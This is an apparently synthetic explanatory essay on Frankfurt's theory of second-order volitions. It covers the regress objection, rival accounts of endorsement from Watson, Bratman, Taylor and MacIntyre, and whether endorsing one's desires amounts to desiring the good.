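# Second-order volition and learning to desire the good: can a person secure the endorsement of their own desires alone?

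## What does it mean to want one's own desires?

A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also wish she did not want it. The idea is prominent in the philosophy of action and free will mainly because of the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that taking sides among one's own desires is essential to being a person. An older tradition, going back to Aristotle, examines how people come to want what is good. Both raise the question of how much of this a person can do without other people.

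A smoker's wish for a cigarette is a first-order desire, meaning a desire for something other than a desire. She probably also has a conflicting first-order desire to stay off cigarettes. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves her to act her "will". Her wish to be rid of the craving is a second-order desire, which is a desire to have or not to have some first-order desire. If she also wants her desire to abstain to be the one that moves her, she has a second-order volition, a desire that a particular first-order desire be her will. She could have that volition without minding the craving much, as long as it didn't move her to smoke.

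People can easily mistake a conflict between first-order desires for a higher-order desire. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, 67.7% of American adults who smoked in 2022 said they wanted to quit, and 8.8% managed to that year. Wanting to quit is a first-order desire because it is a desire to do something. A smoker may have no view about her craving and want to quit because cigarettes are expensive. The figures don't measure how many of those smokers wanted their craving not to move them.

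### Frankfurt's account

Frankfurt laid out these terms in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). He wanted an account of what we are that does not depend on biology. A member of another species could in principle be a person, and a human being could fail to be one. Other animals want things and make choices, and some even appear to deliberate. But only humans seemed to him able to want preferences and purposes different from those they have.

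Frankfurt used "want" very loosely. A person can want something while feeling nothing about it, being unaware of wanting it, or sincerely believing that she does not want it. She can also want to avoid it at the same time. The same is true of desires about desires, so people can be wrong about what they want to want.

Frankfurt defined the will more strictly. A desire counts as someone's will only if it moves her "all the way to action", or would do so if she acted. This also separates the will from intention. A smoker may go to a party with a settled intention not to smoke, then smoke anyway. Her will, in Frankfurt's sense, was to have the cigarette despite that intention.

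Frankfurt uses the case of a physician to distinguish second-order volitions from second-order desires in general. The physician treats drug addicts with psychotherapy and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like, so he wants to want the drug. He wants a real craving that inclines him to some degree to take it, since the sensations alone would not teach him what he hopes to learn. But he does not want to take the drug, and he may prudently put it out of his own reach before the craving arrives. Giving him a dose now might satisfy no desire he has. He has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition, because he does not want the craving to be his will.

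The physician wants a desire that he does not yet have. A second-order volition ordinarily requires that the desire already be there, because nobody can coherently want a desire to move them to act unless they have it. Frankfurt's example is a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be what motivates him. He already wants to concentrate, but some other desire may move him when the time comes. (Frankfurt allows in a note for odd exceptions, such as an admirer who wants to be moved by whatever moves his hero, without knowing what that is.) A person can therefore lack the desire they would like to have, as the physician does, or have it but be moved by a different one.

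Frankfurt used the word "person" only for creatures with second-order volitions. He conceded that this was somewhat arbitrary, since a creature with second-order desires but no second-order volitions would already differ a good deal from a brute animal. He called creatures that have first-order desires but no second-order volitions wantons. They include all non-human animals that have desires, all very young children and perhaps some adults, and the rest of us sometimes act wantonly. A wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants, and put off one satisfaction for the sake of another, but he never considers whether his desires are desirable. Frankfurt therefore held that reason is necessary for being a person, because only a rational creature can become critically aware of its own will, but not sufficient.

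### Three addicts

The best-known cases in the essay are three drug addicts with the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it, but always fails. Both of his conflicting desires are his in the sense that they occur in him. But by forming a second-order volition, Frankfurt argues, he identifies himself with the desire to abstain and withdraws from the desire for the drug. This is how he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take it. A general word for accepting a desire as one's own in this way is endorsement. A second-order volition is one candidate for what endorsement is. Other theories propose other attitudes, partly because, as Watson objected, a desire about a desire seems to be just another desire.

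The second addict is a wanton. He may also be torn between wanting the drug and wanting to refrain, perhaps through conditioning. But he has no stake in which desire he acts on, so he neither wins nor loses when he acts on the stronger one.

The third is delighted to be addicted. If his craving began to fade he would take steps to bring it back.

| Addict | What he wants | What he wants to want | Is his will free? |
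|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | To take the drug, and to refrain | He wants the desire to refrain to move him | No. He does not have the will he wants |
| Wanton | To take the drug, and perhaps to refrain | Nothing. He has no volition either way | No. He has no volition for his will to match |
| Willing | To take the drug | He wants the desire for the drug to move him | No. The craving would move him whatever he wanted |

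The last row is surprising because Frankfurt denies that the willing addict's will is free, even though the addict does what he wants and acts on the desire he wants to act on.

### Free action and free will

Frankfurt roughly accepted the familiar view that being free means doing what one wants to do, but as an account of free action. He argued that freedom of the will concerns the desires themselves, and that a person has it when she is free to have the will she wants. Freedom of action is not sufficient for this, since an animal may be free to run in any direction it likes and we do not conclude that it has free will. It is not necessary either. If someone has emptied the smoker's packet without her knowing, she has lost the freedom to smoke, but her will is as free or unfree as before.

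*Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a teaching handout by the philosopher Ted Sider, uses conditionals to explain the word "free" in that last clause. A person who did something had freedom of action if she willed to do it and, had she willed to do something else, would have done that instead. She had freedom of the will if her will was the one she wanted and, had she wanted a different will, she would have had that one. The willing addict has the will he wants, but he lacks freedom of the will because, had he wanted to be moved by a desire to abstain, his craving would still have moved him to take the drug, as it does the unwilling addict. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of lecture notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, makes the same point by describing a free will as at least partly a function of the person's volitions, whereas the willing addict's will merely happens to coincide with his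 volitions.

The willing addict does take the drug freely, though. Frankfurt treats his desire as overdetermined, meaning that it moves him both because he is addicted and because he wants it to, and either would have been enough. He may therefore be morally responsible for taking the drug. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, says that the willing addict acts freely but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he acts from a desire he wants to act on.

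According to Frankfurt, a person can feel the lack of free will when his will and his volitions diverge, and also when they agree but he realises that the agreement is "only a happy chance". Suppose the smoker resolves to quit and that same week catches a virus that destroys her taste for tobacco. She now has the will she wanted, but she would have lost the taste whatever she had resolved, and it may return if the virus clears up. She has not secured the will she endorses, because to secure something is to have it reliably and not by luck. A reliable desire is not enough either, since the willing addict's craving is about as reliable as a desire can be, yet it matches his volition only by luck. Securing endorsement therefore takes both a reliable ability to form endorsements and a reliable ability to have the desires one endorses.

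Freedom of the will need not take effort. Frankfurt observed that some people are kind whenever they want to be kind, with no forethought or self-control, while others who want to be kind find themselves being nasty.

It also doesn't obviously require people to bring the match about by themselves. The full remark contrasts happy chance with a match that is the person's "own doing", which one could read as ruling out help. Later in the essay, however, Frankfurt finds no incoherence in supposing that some agency other than the person is responsible for his having free will. The two passages are consistent if what matters is that his will now conforms to his volitions, however that came about. That reading is reasonable, but it leaves a worry. A set of course notes from Pomona College asks whether it matters how the conformity comes about, if a person's mind is in step with itself only because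 of, say, his upbringing.

### Endorsing a desire and desiring the good

Frankfurt was explicit that the desires people endorse need not be good ones. Second-order volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. A person need not form them from a moral point of view, and may form them capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. He mentions people who are effortlessly kind when they want to be kind and people who are nasty when they want to be nasty, and on his account both enjoy the same freedom.

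Having the desires one wants to have is a different achievement from desiring the good, which means wanting what is in fact worth wanting, for its own sake. A contented bully can have the desires he wants without desiring the good. It also seems possible to desire the good without endorsing that desire. For example, a man whose family taught him that pity is weakness might want to help whenever he sees someone in trouble, for that person's sake, but be ashamed of this desire and wish he were harder.

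### Three ways of depending on others

Either achievement might depend on other people, and in different ways. The most useful distinctions come from work on autonomy, which means governing oneself by desires and values that are one's own. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, describes a division between causal and constitutive accounts. On a causal account, relationships and surroundings help a person develop autonomy and keep exercising it, but a definition of autonomy need mention only the person's own psychology. On a constitutive account, the social conditions are part of the definition. Causal dependence can be of two kinds, since a person may need others to become autonomous but not to stay so. Lee (2023), in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, cites the philosopher Linda Barclay for the view that sustaining autonomy depends both on having developed within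 a network of relationships and on remaining in one. Together with constitutive dependence, this makes three kinds, which apply to wanting one's own desires and to desiring the good as much as to autonomy.

Dependence is developmental when a person needs others to acquire a capacity. For example, a child may learn from her father's questions to ask herself whether she wants her temper to determine what she does. She may keep asking herself this long after he dies.

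A person's dependence on others is sustaining when she needs them to keep a capacity she already has. For example, a woman who quit smoking with two friends may be able to hold to the desires she endorses only while the three still meet.

A relation to other people is constitutive of a capacity when it is part of having that capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes Marina Oshana's argument that slavery is incompatible with autonomy because being autonomous includes having actual power over the direction of one's life. On her view, an enslaved man who wholeheartedly accepted his condition would still lack autonomy, even if nothing had damaged his ability to reflect on his desires.

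## What gives a desire about a desire its authority?

According to Frankfurt, the unwilling addict's second-order volition shows where he stands. But that volition is still a desire. It occurs in the same mind as his craving, he may never have chosen it, and he always acts on the craving instead. It isn't obvious why the volition should count as his own view when the craving does not.

A person might also want to have a second-order volition. This would be a third-order desire, and we could ask what gives it authority too. If every desire needs a higher one to endorse it, the series never ends. If the series does stop, it stops at a desire he has not endorsed, and we have to explain how that desire can give authority to the ones below it. Philosophers call this the regress objection.

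Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, treats the missing authority and the endless series as separate problems. The series can end without its last desire having authority. Hardly anyone forms fourth-order desires, so in practice the series is short. Frankfurt remarked in 1971 that common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from going on forever. But if a smoker stops at her second-order volition because she is tired, her tiredness doesn't give the volition any authority.

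### Watson's objection and his alternative

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order volitions. Suppose a smoker wants to be moved by her desire to abstain, because of health warnings. She also wants to be moved by her desire for a cigarette, because she admires people who don't fuss about their health. She doesn't care which of these volitions prevails, just as Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care which of his cravings does. Watson concluded that higher-order desires only add to the number of desires in conflict.

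He also thought Frankfurt had misdescribed how people deliberate. They usually ask which action is most worth pursuing, and only rarely which of their desires they want to be moved by. They may even decide to do something they had no desire to do before. If the smoker concludes that she should quit, her reasons for quitting are also reasons to want her desire to quit to prevail. On this view, her second-order volition follows from a judgment about what to do, and whatever authority it has comes from that judgment.

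Watson therefore replaced the distinction between orders of desire with one between valuing and desiring. A person's valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what she should do all things considered. Her motivational system consists of the considerations that actually move her. The two systems must overlap a good deal, since we would doubt that someone valued a thing she was never inclined to pursue. She acts unfreely when her motivational system moves her against her values.

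One of Watson's examples is a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees no value at all in drowning the child, not even a small value that her love outweighs. Estrangement from a desire can also be lasting. Watson describes a man who believes his sexual desires are the devil's work and thinks he loses nothing by abstaining, unlike a celibate who thinks he is giving up something good for a better life.

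Watson identified a person's values with the principles and ends that she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. This excludes some attitudes that sound like values. Someone whose parents taught her that divorce is wicked may still feel guilty at the thought of it long after she has stopped seeing any justification for staying married. Watson classed this feeling with the appetites because it persists regardless of her judgment. His definition also excludes judgments that a desire has temporarily distorted. After three drinks, the smoker may sincerely say that one cigarette is worth it, though she would have denied this an hour earlier and will deny it tomorrow.

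Watson can end the regress of endorsements at a person's values. A person can reject any one of her values, but only by relying on others. If she tried to reject them all at once, she would have no point of view left from which to do it. Her values as a whole therefore need no endorsement from anything else.

Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Watson only moves the regress from desires to values, because he offers no criteria for telling whether a person's values are rational. We can ask why a value deserves precedence, just as we can with a desire. Piper is right if the question is whether a person's values are good, since being unable to step outside all of them does not make any of them correct. But the regress concerned which desires are a person's own, and for that it may be enough that she has no standpoint outside her values.

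Scanlon helps explain how a judgment could have an authority that a mere desire lacks. He imagines a teacher deciding whether to give the lead in the school play to the daughter of a man he hates. It keeps seeming to the teacher that the pleasure this would give his rival is a reason to deny her the part, although he judges that it is no reason at all. His judgment contradicts this impression, and so can overrule it. Two impulses, by contrast, can only push against each other. Frankfurt often described first-order desires as bare impulses, and Scanlon points out that a higher-order volition could overpower desires so described but not overrule them.

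The more serious difficulty for Watson is that people can stand behind a desire without judging that it is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* quotes Frankfurt, who expected that he would go on loving his children even if he somehow concluded that it was not desirable for him to seek their well-being, and that he would not regard that love as alien to him. Watson later accepted something close to this in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), where he allowed that a person may wholeheartedly embrace a course of action that she does not think best.

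### Frankfurt's successive answers

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He wrote that when a person identifies himself decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no question about them remains. Watson found this arbitrary. If a decisive commitment is simply a refusal to go any higher, it gives no reason to stop there. And if commitment is what matters, the orders of desire are unnecessary, since a smoker could commit directly to quitting.

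In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt conceded that a desire has no authority merely because it is of a higher order. He tried to show that stopping at a particular order of desire need not be arbitrary by comparing it with checking a sum. Rostbøll's *Freedom as Satisfaction* (2004) sets out the comparison. Someone who has added a column of figures can check the total, then check the check. She has good reason to stop once she has no remaining doubt and believes that any further accurate check would give the same result. Her commitment to the total "resounds" only in the sense that she expects every later check to confirm it. Frankfurt thought a person could similarly decide in favour of a desire without reservation, and that this decision would make the desire fully her own.

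The comparison works for sums because a column of figures has a correct total whatever anyone decides. When the smoker decides in favour of her desire to quit, it is less clear what she could check her decision against. She might check whether quitting is worth it, but then her judgment about that is what gives the desire its authority, much as Watson said.

In his lecture notes *Identification*, Holton (2009) argues that Frankfurt conflated resolving a conflict of desires with checking a sum, where the question is when to end the inquiry. A person resolves a conflict of desires by embracing one desire and treating the other as what Frankfurt called an "outlaw", and can do this without expecting to reach the same conclusion in every later review.

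Holton also doubts that decisions will make a person consistent, as Frankfurt hoped. Someone might decide for desire A over B, for B over C, and for C over A. If she banishes the losing desire for good each time she decides, which desire ends up as her own depends on the order in which she considers them. If she compares A with B first, she rejects B and then chooses C over A. If she starts with B and C, she ends up with A, and if she starts with C and A, she ends up with B.

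A person can also make a decision without standing behind it. The philosopher David Velleman described a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement, but they end up shouting and part as enemies. The man realises only afterwards that old grievances had built up into a decision to end the friendship. If he can make a decision without identifying with it, a decision is not enough to make a desire his own, and something further would again be needed to endorse the decision. Rostbøll reports that Frankfurt gave up the appeal to decision in response to this kind of problem.

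Peeters recounts a separate worry Velleman had about outlawing desires. Freud's patient known as the Rat Man both loved and hated his father, but acknowledged only the love. In Velleman's reading, disowning the hatred made him ill. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas someone can disown a desire while being fully aware of it. That answers the comparison with Freud, but leaves open whether a man's lifelong hatred stops being his because he has taken sides against it.

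Frankfurt's next proposal, in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), was satisfaction. The smoker's endorsing volition is her own if she is satisfied with it, meaning only that she has no tendency to change it. She doesn't have to approve of it, decide anything about it or even think about it. This does stop the regress, because satisfaction is the absence of restlessness rather than another attitude for her to endorse.

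Rostbøll objects that the satisfied person now looks much like a wanton. The smoker has a second-order volition, which a wanton lacks, but she may be as passive towards it as a wanton is towards his cravings, a possibility Watson had raised. Frankfurt saw this danger and added that her lack of interest in change must come from understanding and evaluating her condition. But Rostbøll cannot see how she could evaluate it without taking some stance on it, and satisfaction was attractive because it required no stance. Without this addition, thoughtless contentment is enough to give her volition authority, but adding it lets us ask what gives her evaluation its authority.

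Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, accepted much of this passivity. He described identifying with one's desires as mostly the default, and allowed that a person may accept them "in weary resignation". He also said that free will consists in a harmony between volition and will, and that this harmony could come about by blind chance, whereas in 1971 he had treated a merely lucky match as a lack of free will. Rostbøll notices the same shift, from requiring that a person could have had a different will to requiring only that she be satisfied with the one she has. The shift matters for whether anyone can secure endorsement, because someone who is satisfied by luck is fully satisfied, but only for as long as the luck lasts.

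Frankfurt's account of caring partly makes up for this, because it concerns how desires persist. A person may want to flick away a crumb and be content to act on that desire, yet not mind if it vanished. But if she cares about something, she wants to keep wanting it and will try to revive the desire if it fades. A smoker who cares about quitting might reread her doctor's letter when her resolve weakens.

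Frankfurt used a regress to argue that justification ends with what a person cares about. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, which raises the question of what makes that difference important, and so on. He concluded that things are important to a person only because of what she actually cares about, so she cannot work out what she ought to care about without relying on what she already cares about.

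A person also can't always choose what to care about. Frankfurt uses the term "volitional necessity" for cases in which a person cannot bring herself to will otherwise, and he took these to be the best evidence of where she stands. His example, which Scanlon discusses, is Lord Fawn in Trollope's *The Eustace Diamonds*. Fawn thinks it would be a good idea to question an estate steward about his fiancée's conduct, but when he tries, his whole nature revolts and he can't go on.

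The unwilling addict can't help himself either, so inability alone cannot give a desire authority. Frankfurt answered that the addict's craving is against his will, while Fawn's revulsion is not. But then the revulsion's authority depends partly on Fawn's acceptance of it, and acceptance was what we wanted to explain. Scanlon would explain the case by Fawn's judgment. Fawn sees that he is discussing an intimate matter with a coarse man of low class, and he takes this as a conclusive reason to stop. On this account, he is no freer to conclude otherwise than a passenger deciding whether to jump from a moving car. But Fawn may merely have the reflexes of his class, like the person who still feels guilty about divorce, and his inability to continue would look much the same either way.

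### Policies and capacities

The philosopher Michael Bratman looked for authority in a different kind of attitude, the policy, which he understood as an intention that covers a recurring kind of situation, such as always wearing a seat belt. Some policies concern a person's own desires. The smoker might have a policy of not treating her craving as a reason when she decides what to do. She can have this policy even if she still feels the craving and sometimes gives in to it.

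Bratman thought that such policies have authority because they help to make a person one agent with a continuing life, which a passing second-order wish does not. The smoker remembers adopting her policy, intends to keep to it, and makes plans for next month that assume she will. Bratman also took from Frankfurt the requirement that she be satisfied with the policy, which for him meant roughly that no other policy of hers about what to treat as a reason challenges it.

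Bratman's account avoids the regress because a policy gets its authority from its role in organising a person's life, not from a higher policy. But a policy can play that role and still feel like a burden. Suppose a man has spent thirty years following his father's rule that affection should never count in business. The rule has organised his whole career, but he often wishes he were free of it. If he has no rival policy, the account seems to imply that the rule represents where he stands and the wish does not, which may be right but isn't obvious.

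Gerald Dworkin also developed a hierarchical view, which he later revised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in 1976 that a person who identifies with her motives may still lack autonomy if other people's influence produced the identification. By 1988 he no longer required her to identify with her motives. Instead, she needed the ability to alter her preferences after reflecting on them and to make them effective in her actions.

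Dworkin's later view appeals to an ability, which is not a desire and so does not need another desire to endorse it. Unlike satisfaction, this ability also captures the reliability needed to secure endorsement. But two smokers with the same ability could use it in opposite ways, one to get rid of her taste for cigarettes and the other to get rid of her nagging wish to quit. Having the ability doesn't determine which of them sided with the desire that was more truly hers. To determine that, we would have to look at the preferences or values that guided each revision and ask what gives those their authority.

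### Ranking the rankings

Decision theorists reached a similar structure from a different starting point. Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences" (1974) and the economist Amartya Sen's "Rational Fools" (1977) both begin with a person's ranking of her options and allow her to have preferences about that ranking.

Let *s* stand for smoking and *a* for abstaining, and let "≻" mean "is preferred to". Leaving ties aside, a smoker can rank the two options in two ways:

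- R₁: *s* ≻ *a*
- R₂: *a* ≻ *s*

Suppose her actual ranking is R₁, but she would rather have R₂. Writing "≻\*" for a preference between rankings, we get:

- R₂ ≻\* R₁

She isn't contradicting herself, because ≻ compares options and ≻\* compares rankings of options. Sen kept the levels apart in this way to describe, among other things, someone who regards a different ranking as morally better than the one they act on. Jeffrey put everything into one ranking. He took preferences to hold between propositions, and "she prefers abstaining to smoking" is itself a proposition, so she can prefer that it be true rather than false.

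The notation can represent more than approval or rejection of a desire. With a third option, *p*, smoking only at parties, there are six possible rankings. The smoker might most want to have the ranking *a* ≻ *p* ≻ *s*, then *p* ≻ *a* ≻ *s*, and have no view about the order of the other four. If she came to prefer smoking only at parties, she could count this as an improvement while still wishing that she preferred to abstain.

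It also makes the regress easy to see. Nothing prevents a further preference, ≻\*\*, between rankings of rankings. The smoker might find her own disapproval of smoking priggish and wish she were rid of it:

- (R₁ ≻\* R₂) ≻\*\* (R₂ ≻\* R₁)

There are 6 complete rankings of three options without ties, 720 such rankings of those 6, and 720 factorial such rankings of those 720. The notation doesn't identify any level as the smoker's own view.

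A preference between rankings also doesn't show why a person holds it. If a smoker would rather have R₂, which puts not smoking first, than her current ranking R₁, we write R₂ ≻\* R₁ whether she judges that smoking isn't worth it, was frightened by a poster, or has a friend who will pay her to lose the taste. Watson's distinction between values and other desires depends on this difference, since he separated them by their source and not by what they are desires for. Frankfurt's physician, who wants to feel a craving for a drug but not to take it, is also hard to represent, because a ranking that records only which option is preferred overall omits a craving that is outweighed. Holton's person who favours A over B, B over C and C over A has no ranking at all.

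### Which answers survive

The regress stops only at something that has authority without further endorsement. Frankfurt's first two proposals, commitment and decision, don't stop it, because we can still ask whether the person really stands behind either one. Satisfaction does stop it, but if satisfaction is enough, so is mere resignation or good luck. Caring adds persistence, but it still needs acceptance to distinguish devotion from compulsion. Dworkin avoids the regress by asking whether a person has the capacity to govern her desires, rather than which of them are hers.

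Watson's values and Bratman's policies seem to hold up better. Watson has to give up the claim that people stand behind only what they judge best, and Bratman has to accept that a policy can represent a person who is weary of it. These concessions are smaller because both accounts still distinguish taking a position from merely ceasing to object.

All of these answers look for authority inside one person's mind. None makes a relation to anyone else part of what endorsement is, though some philosophers think it should be. They leave room for developmental and sustaining dependence, since the smoker may have learned from her parents how to judge what is worth doing, and may need friends to help her keep to her policy. Frankfurt's comparison with arithmetic fits this inward focus least well, because the person adding up the column does not decide what counts as adding it correctly.

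## Is having the desires one endorses the same as desiring the good?

Someone can be quite sure of a total and still have added the column wrongly. If there is also a fact about what is worth wanting, a person could endorse a desire without reservation and be mistaken about its object. Endorsement and goodness can combine in four ways:

| | The person endorses the desire | The person does not endorse it |
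|---|---|---|
| Good desire | A nurse wants her patients to be comfortable, for their sake, and is glad that this moves her | Huckleberry Finn wants to protect a man who has escaped from slavery, and believes he should turn him in |
| Bad desire | A bully enjoys frightening people and wants to go on enjoying it | A woman wants her friend's business to fail, out of envy, and hates wanting it |

If everyone were like the nurse or the envious woman, people would endorse their good desires and disown their bad ones. But we should distinguish having the desires one endorses from desiring the good, because the bully and Huck each achieve one without the other.

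In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1885), Huck, a white boy from a slaveholding town, travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping slavery. Huck believes he is wronging the woman who owns Jim by helping him escape. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but when two armed men ask about the other person on his raft, he can't bring himself to do it and tells them the man is white. Afterwards he feels low because he is sure he has done wrong.

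Huck desires the good here only if he wants Jim to be free for Jim's sake. If he is just too squeamish to watch an arrest, he wants to avoid seeing it, which happens to help Jim.

Huck may endorse his desire later in the novel, when he writes a letter giving Jim away, then tears it up and decides that he will go to hell. He still judges that helping Jim is wrong, so on Watson's view, which ties endorsement to a person's values, he doesn't endorse his desire to help. But he has settled which desire will move him and has given up trying to reform, which looks much like endorsement in Frankfurt's sense. The scene in the canoe is the clearer example of an unendorsed good desire, because there Huck neither judges that he should protect Jim nor wants to be someone who would.

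Frankfurt never denied that people like the bully are possible. Other philosophers have thought that an endorsement like the bully's lacks something because of what he endorses.

### The dictator's son

Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, imagined JoJo, a brutal dictator's son who grows up to be just like his father and fully embraces his father's values. JoJo tortures a peasant on a whim. He does it because he wants to, not because anyone forces him. He is content to be moved by such desires and sees nothing wrong with living this way, so he seems to meet both Frankfurt's and Watson's conditions for acting from a desire of his own. Wolf argued that he is still not responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.

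Wolf proposed that responsibility requires sanity, by which she meant roughly the ability to know what one is doing and to tell right from wrong. Requiring a responsible person to have created himself would rule everyone out, since he would already need a self to do the creating. Other people didn't choose their upbringing any more than JoJo did, but they can recognise that some of the values they grew up with are mistaken and change them, whereas JoJo can't see what is wrong with his.

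Wolf's conclusion is about responsibility, not about whether JoJo's values are his own. Her case works only if they are, because she was arguing against theories on which acting from one's own deepest values is enough for responsibility. Sanity in Wolf's sense is also only an ability. A cruel man who could see that cruelty is wrong, but doesn't care to think about it, is sane and can endorse his cruelty. So even if Wolf is right, a responsible person must be able to recognise the good but need not desire it.

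Wolf also appealed to what she called our "pretheoretical intuitions" about JoJo, but other people do not clearly share hers. In *Good Selves, True Selves*, Faraci and Shoemaker describe their earlier experiment, *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010), in which participants blamed JoJo slightly less than a man who did the same thing without such a childhood. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated JoJo's blameworthiness at about 5 and the other man's at about 6. Faraci and Shoemaker suggested that people blame JoJo less because his upbringing made it harder for him to see why he shouldn't torture anyone. This fits a version of Wolf's view in which sanity comes in degrees.

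### Wanting a desire and thinking it worthy

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor objected to Frankfurt's account of endorsement more directly. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* traces his central term, strong evaluation, to his paper "Responsibility for Self" (1976), later revised as "What is Human Agency?" (1985). Taylor agreed with Frankfurt that people are distinctive in evaluating their own desires. But according to the profile *Charles Taylor*, he thought Frankfurt's theory of personhood was incomplete because it didn't distinguish between two quite different ways people can evaluate desires.

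In a weak evaluation, a person compares desires by how much she wants what they would bring her. For example, she may give up a beach holiday for a walking holiday because she only has a week. She has nothing against the desire for the beach, and would satisfy both desires if she had two weeks. In a strong evaluation, she judges the worth of the desire itself. If she refuses to act on her spite towards a colleague because spite is petty, she would still refuse even if acting on it would do her no harm.

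Both kinds of evaluation can lead to a second-order volition. Two smokers might each want to be moved by their desire to abstain. One is saving money, and would happily give in to her craving if cigarettes were free. The other thinks it is degrading to be controlled by a craving. Frankfurt's definition does not distinguish between them. Taylor thought that only the second smoker's evaluation expresses what kind of person she wants to be. She makes it in terms such as "noble" and "base", which she has learned as part of a language she shares with others.

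Strong evaluation connects endorsement with the good because the person making it appeals to a standard that she doesn't think depends on her own wishes. If the woman with the spiteful streak stopped minding it, she would have become worse by her present standard, whereas if she stopped liking walking, she would only have changed. She also has to accept that she could be wrong about what is petty.

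But a strong evaluator may be wrong about which desires are worthy. Strong evaluation requires her to see a desire as worthy, and she can do this when it isn't. JoJo could be a strong evaluator who despises mercy as a weakness. In the canoe, Huck strongly evaluates his own desire and condemns it. Taylor's account explains how a person can aim at the good in endorsing her desires and still be wrong about what is good.

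Taylor may also require too much for endorsement. A man might hope never to lose his love of chess without thinking that this love is noble or that people who are bored by chess are lower. He seems to endorse the desire fully. Taylor could reply that this endorsement tells us little about who the man is, but that reply would concede that people can endorse desires without evaluating them strongly.

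### Reasons to care

In *Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity*, MacIntyre (2016) begins with occasions when people have good reason to reflect on their desires, such as when students decide what work to prepare for or someone decides whether to marry. Suppose a student wants to be a surgeon and is glad to have that desire. MacIntyre would have her ask whether she has good reason to want to be a surgeon. In his review of the book, Kraut highlights MacIntyre's thesis that nobody does well by acting on a desire for something she has no good reason to want.

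According to Kraut, MacIntyre's standard for good reasons to want something is human flourishing. People, like wolves and dolphins, can flourish or fail to flourish, and people flourish by developing their powers. If becoming a surgeon would stunt the student's powers, she lacks good reason to want it, however much she cares about it and however content she is to care.

Frankfurt reversed this order, holding that caring about something can itself create reasons. His favourite example was parental love. Parents ordinarily love a newborn without first judging that its merits make it deserve love, and because they love the child, its needs become reasons for them to act. In the same way, if the student cares about surgery, anatomy exams and long hours of practice become important to her, and she need not first have judged that surgery is worth caring about. If someone insists that she justify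 caring about it, Frankfurt's earlier regress applies, and she can answer only by appealing to other things she cares about.

Frankfurt accepted that people like JoJo could be wholehearted and also thoroughly wicked. He thought the function of love is to make a life meaningful to the person living it, not to make people good.

The example of parents is strong, because a father who had to establish his daughter's merits before he could love her would seem to be missing something. The student's case seems to favour MacIntyre. If she realises after five years that she only wanted to be a surgeon because she admired her uncle, she will probably say that she was wrong to want it, not merely that she has stopped wanting it.

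Neither example settles the matter, though, because each philosopher can explain the other's example in his own terms. MacIntyre can say that loving one's children is part of human flourishing, so parents have good reason to do it even if they never think about that reason. Frankfurt can say that the student always cared about living her own life and has now noticed that surgery conflicts with this.

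MacIntyre admitted that he had reached an impasse in two disputes over his Aristotelian position. In the book's second chapter, *Theory, practice, and their social contexts*, he wrote that the two sides in each "are unable to identify standards shared with their opponents". One dispute was with expressivists, who hold that calling something good expresses an attitude and doesn't state a fact. The other was with a view very close to Frankfurt's about how practical reasoning depends on what we care about. Kraut groups Frankfurt with the expressivists, but the two disputes can be separated. A person could think some lives really are better than others and still agree with Frankfurt that we don't need to consult this fact before we love someone.

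MacIntyre suspected that academic philosophy was partly to blame for the impasse. Philosophers write mostly for classrooms and journals, in language unlike most people's, and so may misrepresent what most people are committed to. He therefore looked at how people actually reason, including when they deliberate together. His last chapter recounts four lives, among them those of the novelist Vasily Grossman and the judge Sandra Day O'Connor. Kraut doubts that the book will end the disagreement and isn't convinced that philosophy would be better off if it did.

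Both sides can nevertheless accept that the bully endorses his cruelty. MacIntyre's thesis is about when people do well, and people who endorse desires they have no good reason for are among those who do badly. He and Frankfurt disagree about whether the bully has made a mistake. MacIntyre thinks he has, because he is wrong about what is worth wanting. On Frankfurt's view, the bully can discover a mistake only through something else he cares about, such as being loved, and he may not care about anything that would reveal one.

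### Experiments on the "true self"

Many readers agree with Frankfurt that the unwilling addict's craving is not really his own. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have studied a related judgment by asking people which of someone's traits or desires belong to his "true self", the person he really is deep down.

In their first study, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) gave 130 participants short stories about people who had changed. Some had changed for the better, for example by starting to treat ethnic minorities with respect. Others had changed for the worse or in a morally neutral way, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, their "surface self" or neither. They chose the true self more often for good changes than for bad ones. A second study with 201 participants found that the answers also depended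 on the participants' own moral values.

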